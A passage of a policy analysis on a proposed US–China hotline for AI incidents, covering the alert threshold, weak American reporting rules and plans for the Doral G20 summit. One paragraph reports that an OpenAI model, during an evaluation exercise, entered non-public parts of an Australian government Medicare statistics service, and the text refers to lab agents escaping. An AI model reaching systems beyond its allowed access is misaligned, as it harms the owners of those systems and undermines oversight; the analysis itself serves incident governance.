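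Official descriptions of the threshold varied. In New York, Bessent's proposal covered incidents that amounted to national security events. The summit texts dropped that qualification and referred only to "incidents". By November, Bessent was talking about "serious" incidents. The wording chosen would determine how often the channel was used, anywhere from once a decade to once a week.

OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Australia is a US ally, and on these facts the harm was small. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's health database instead, Beijing would have seen an American system inside Chinese government computers.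 An American official could reasonably have decided that some health statistics did not meet the "national security" threshold, but a Chinese official would almost certainly have disagreed.

The sending government must also learn of the incident in time, and the United States is in a weaker position than China to do so. American reporting rules are much looser, and no federal law requires a lab to report that its agents have escaped. Washington had therefore promised prompt warnings about events that its own companies were mostly free to keep to themselves. It could fix this without Beijing's help by asking the labs to commit to telling one named office within hours. The accord that Trump and six companies signed four days after the summit would have been a natural place for this commitment.

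Kyle Chan of Brookings, who had expected very little from the talks, thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even that. Kelly and colleagues argued in September that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and a modest start could help build one. Without revealing any secrets, officials could send each other routine messages about incidents that are already public and learn whether the line works and who answers it.

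The SI Dialogue session due in November may not have taken place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Korea Times had taken "next exchange" in the fact sheet to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent also treated Shenzhen as the occasion to advance the dialogue. The presidents' conversation may therefore have been the session. If so, two sessions had passed without a known meeting of the technical specialists who would have to run the dialogue.

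### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami. In September each had said he intended to attend the summit hosted by the other, and Trump had just been to Xi's in Shenzhen. G20 leaders were also due to review the Carolina Principles at the Doral summit.

A summit would be a convenient time to name the offices at each end of the channel, since the two presidents could simply order it and neither side would have to concede anything. Writing the list of incidents that trigger an alert needs engineers and several days, so it would be better done elsewhere. With the trade truce running out in January, tariffs would also compete for the leaders' time, as they had in New York.
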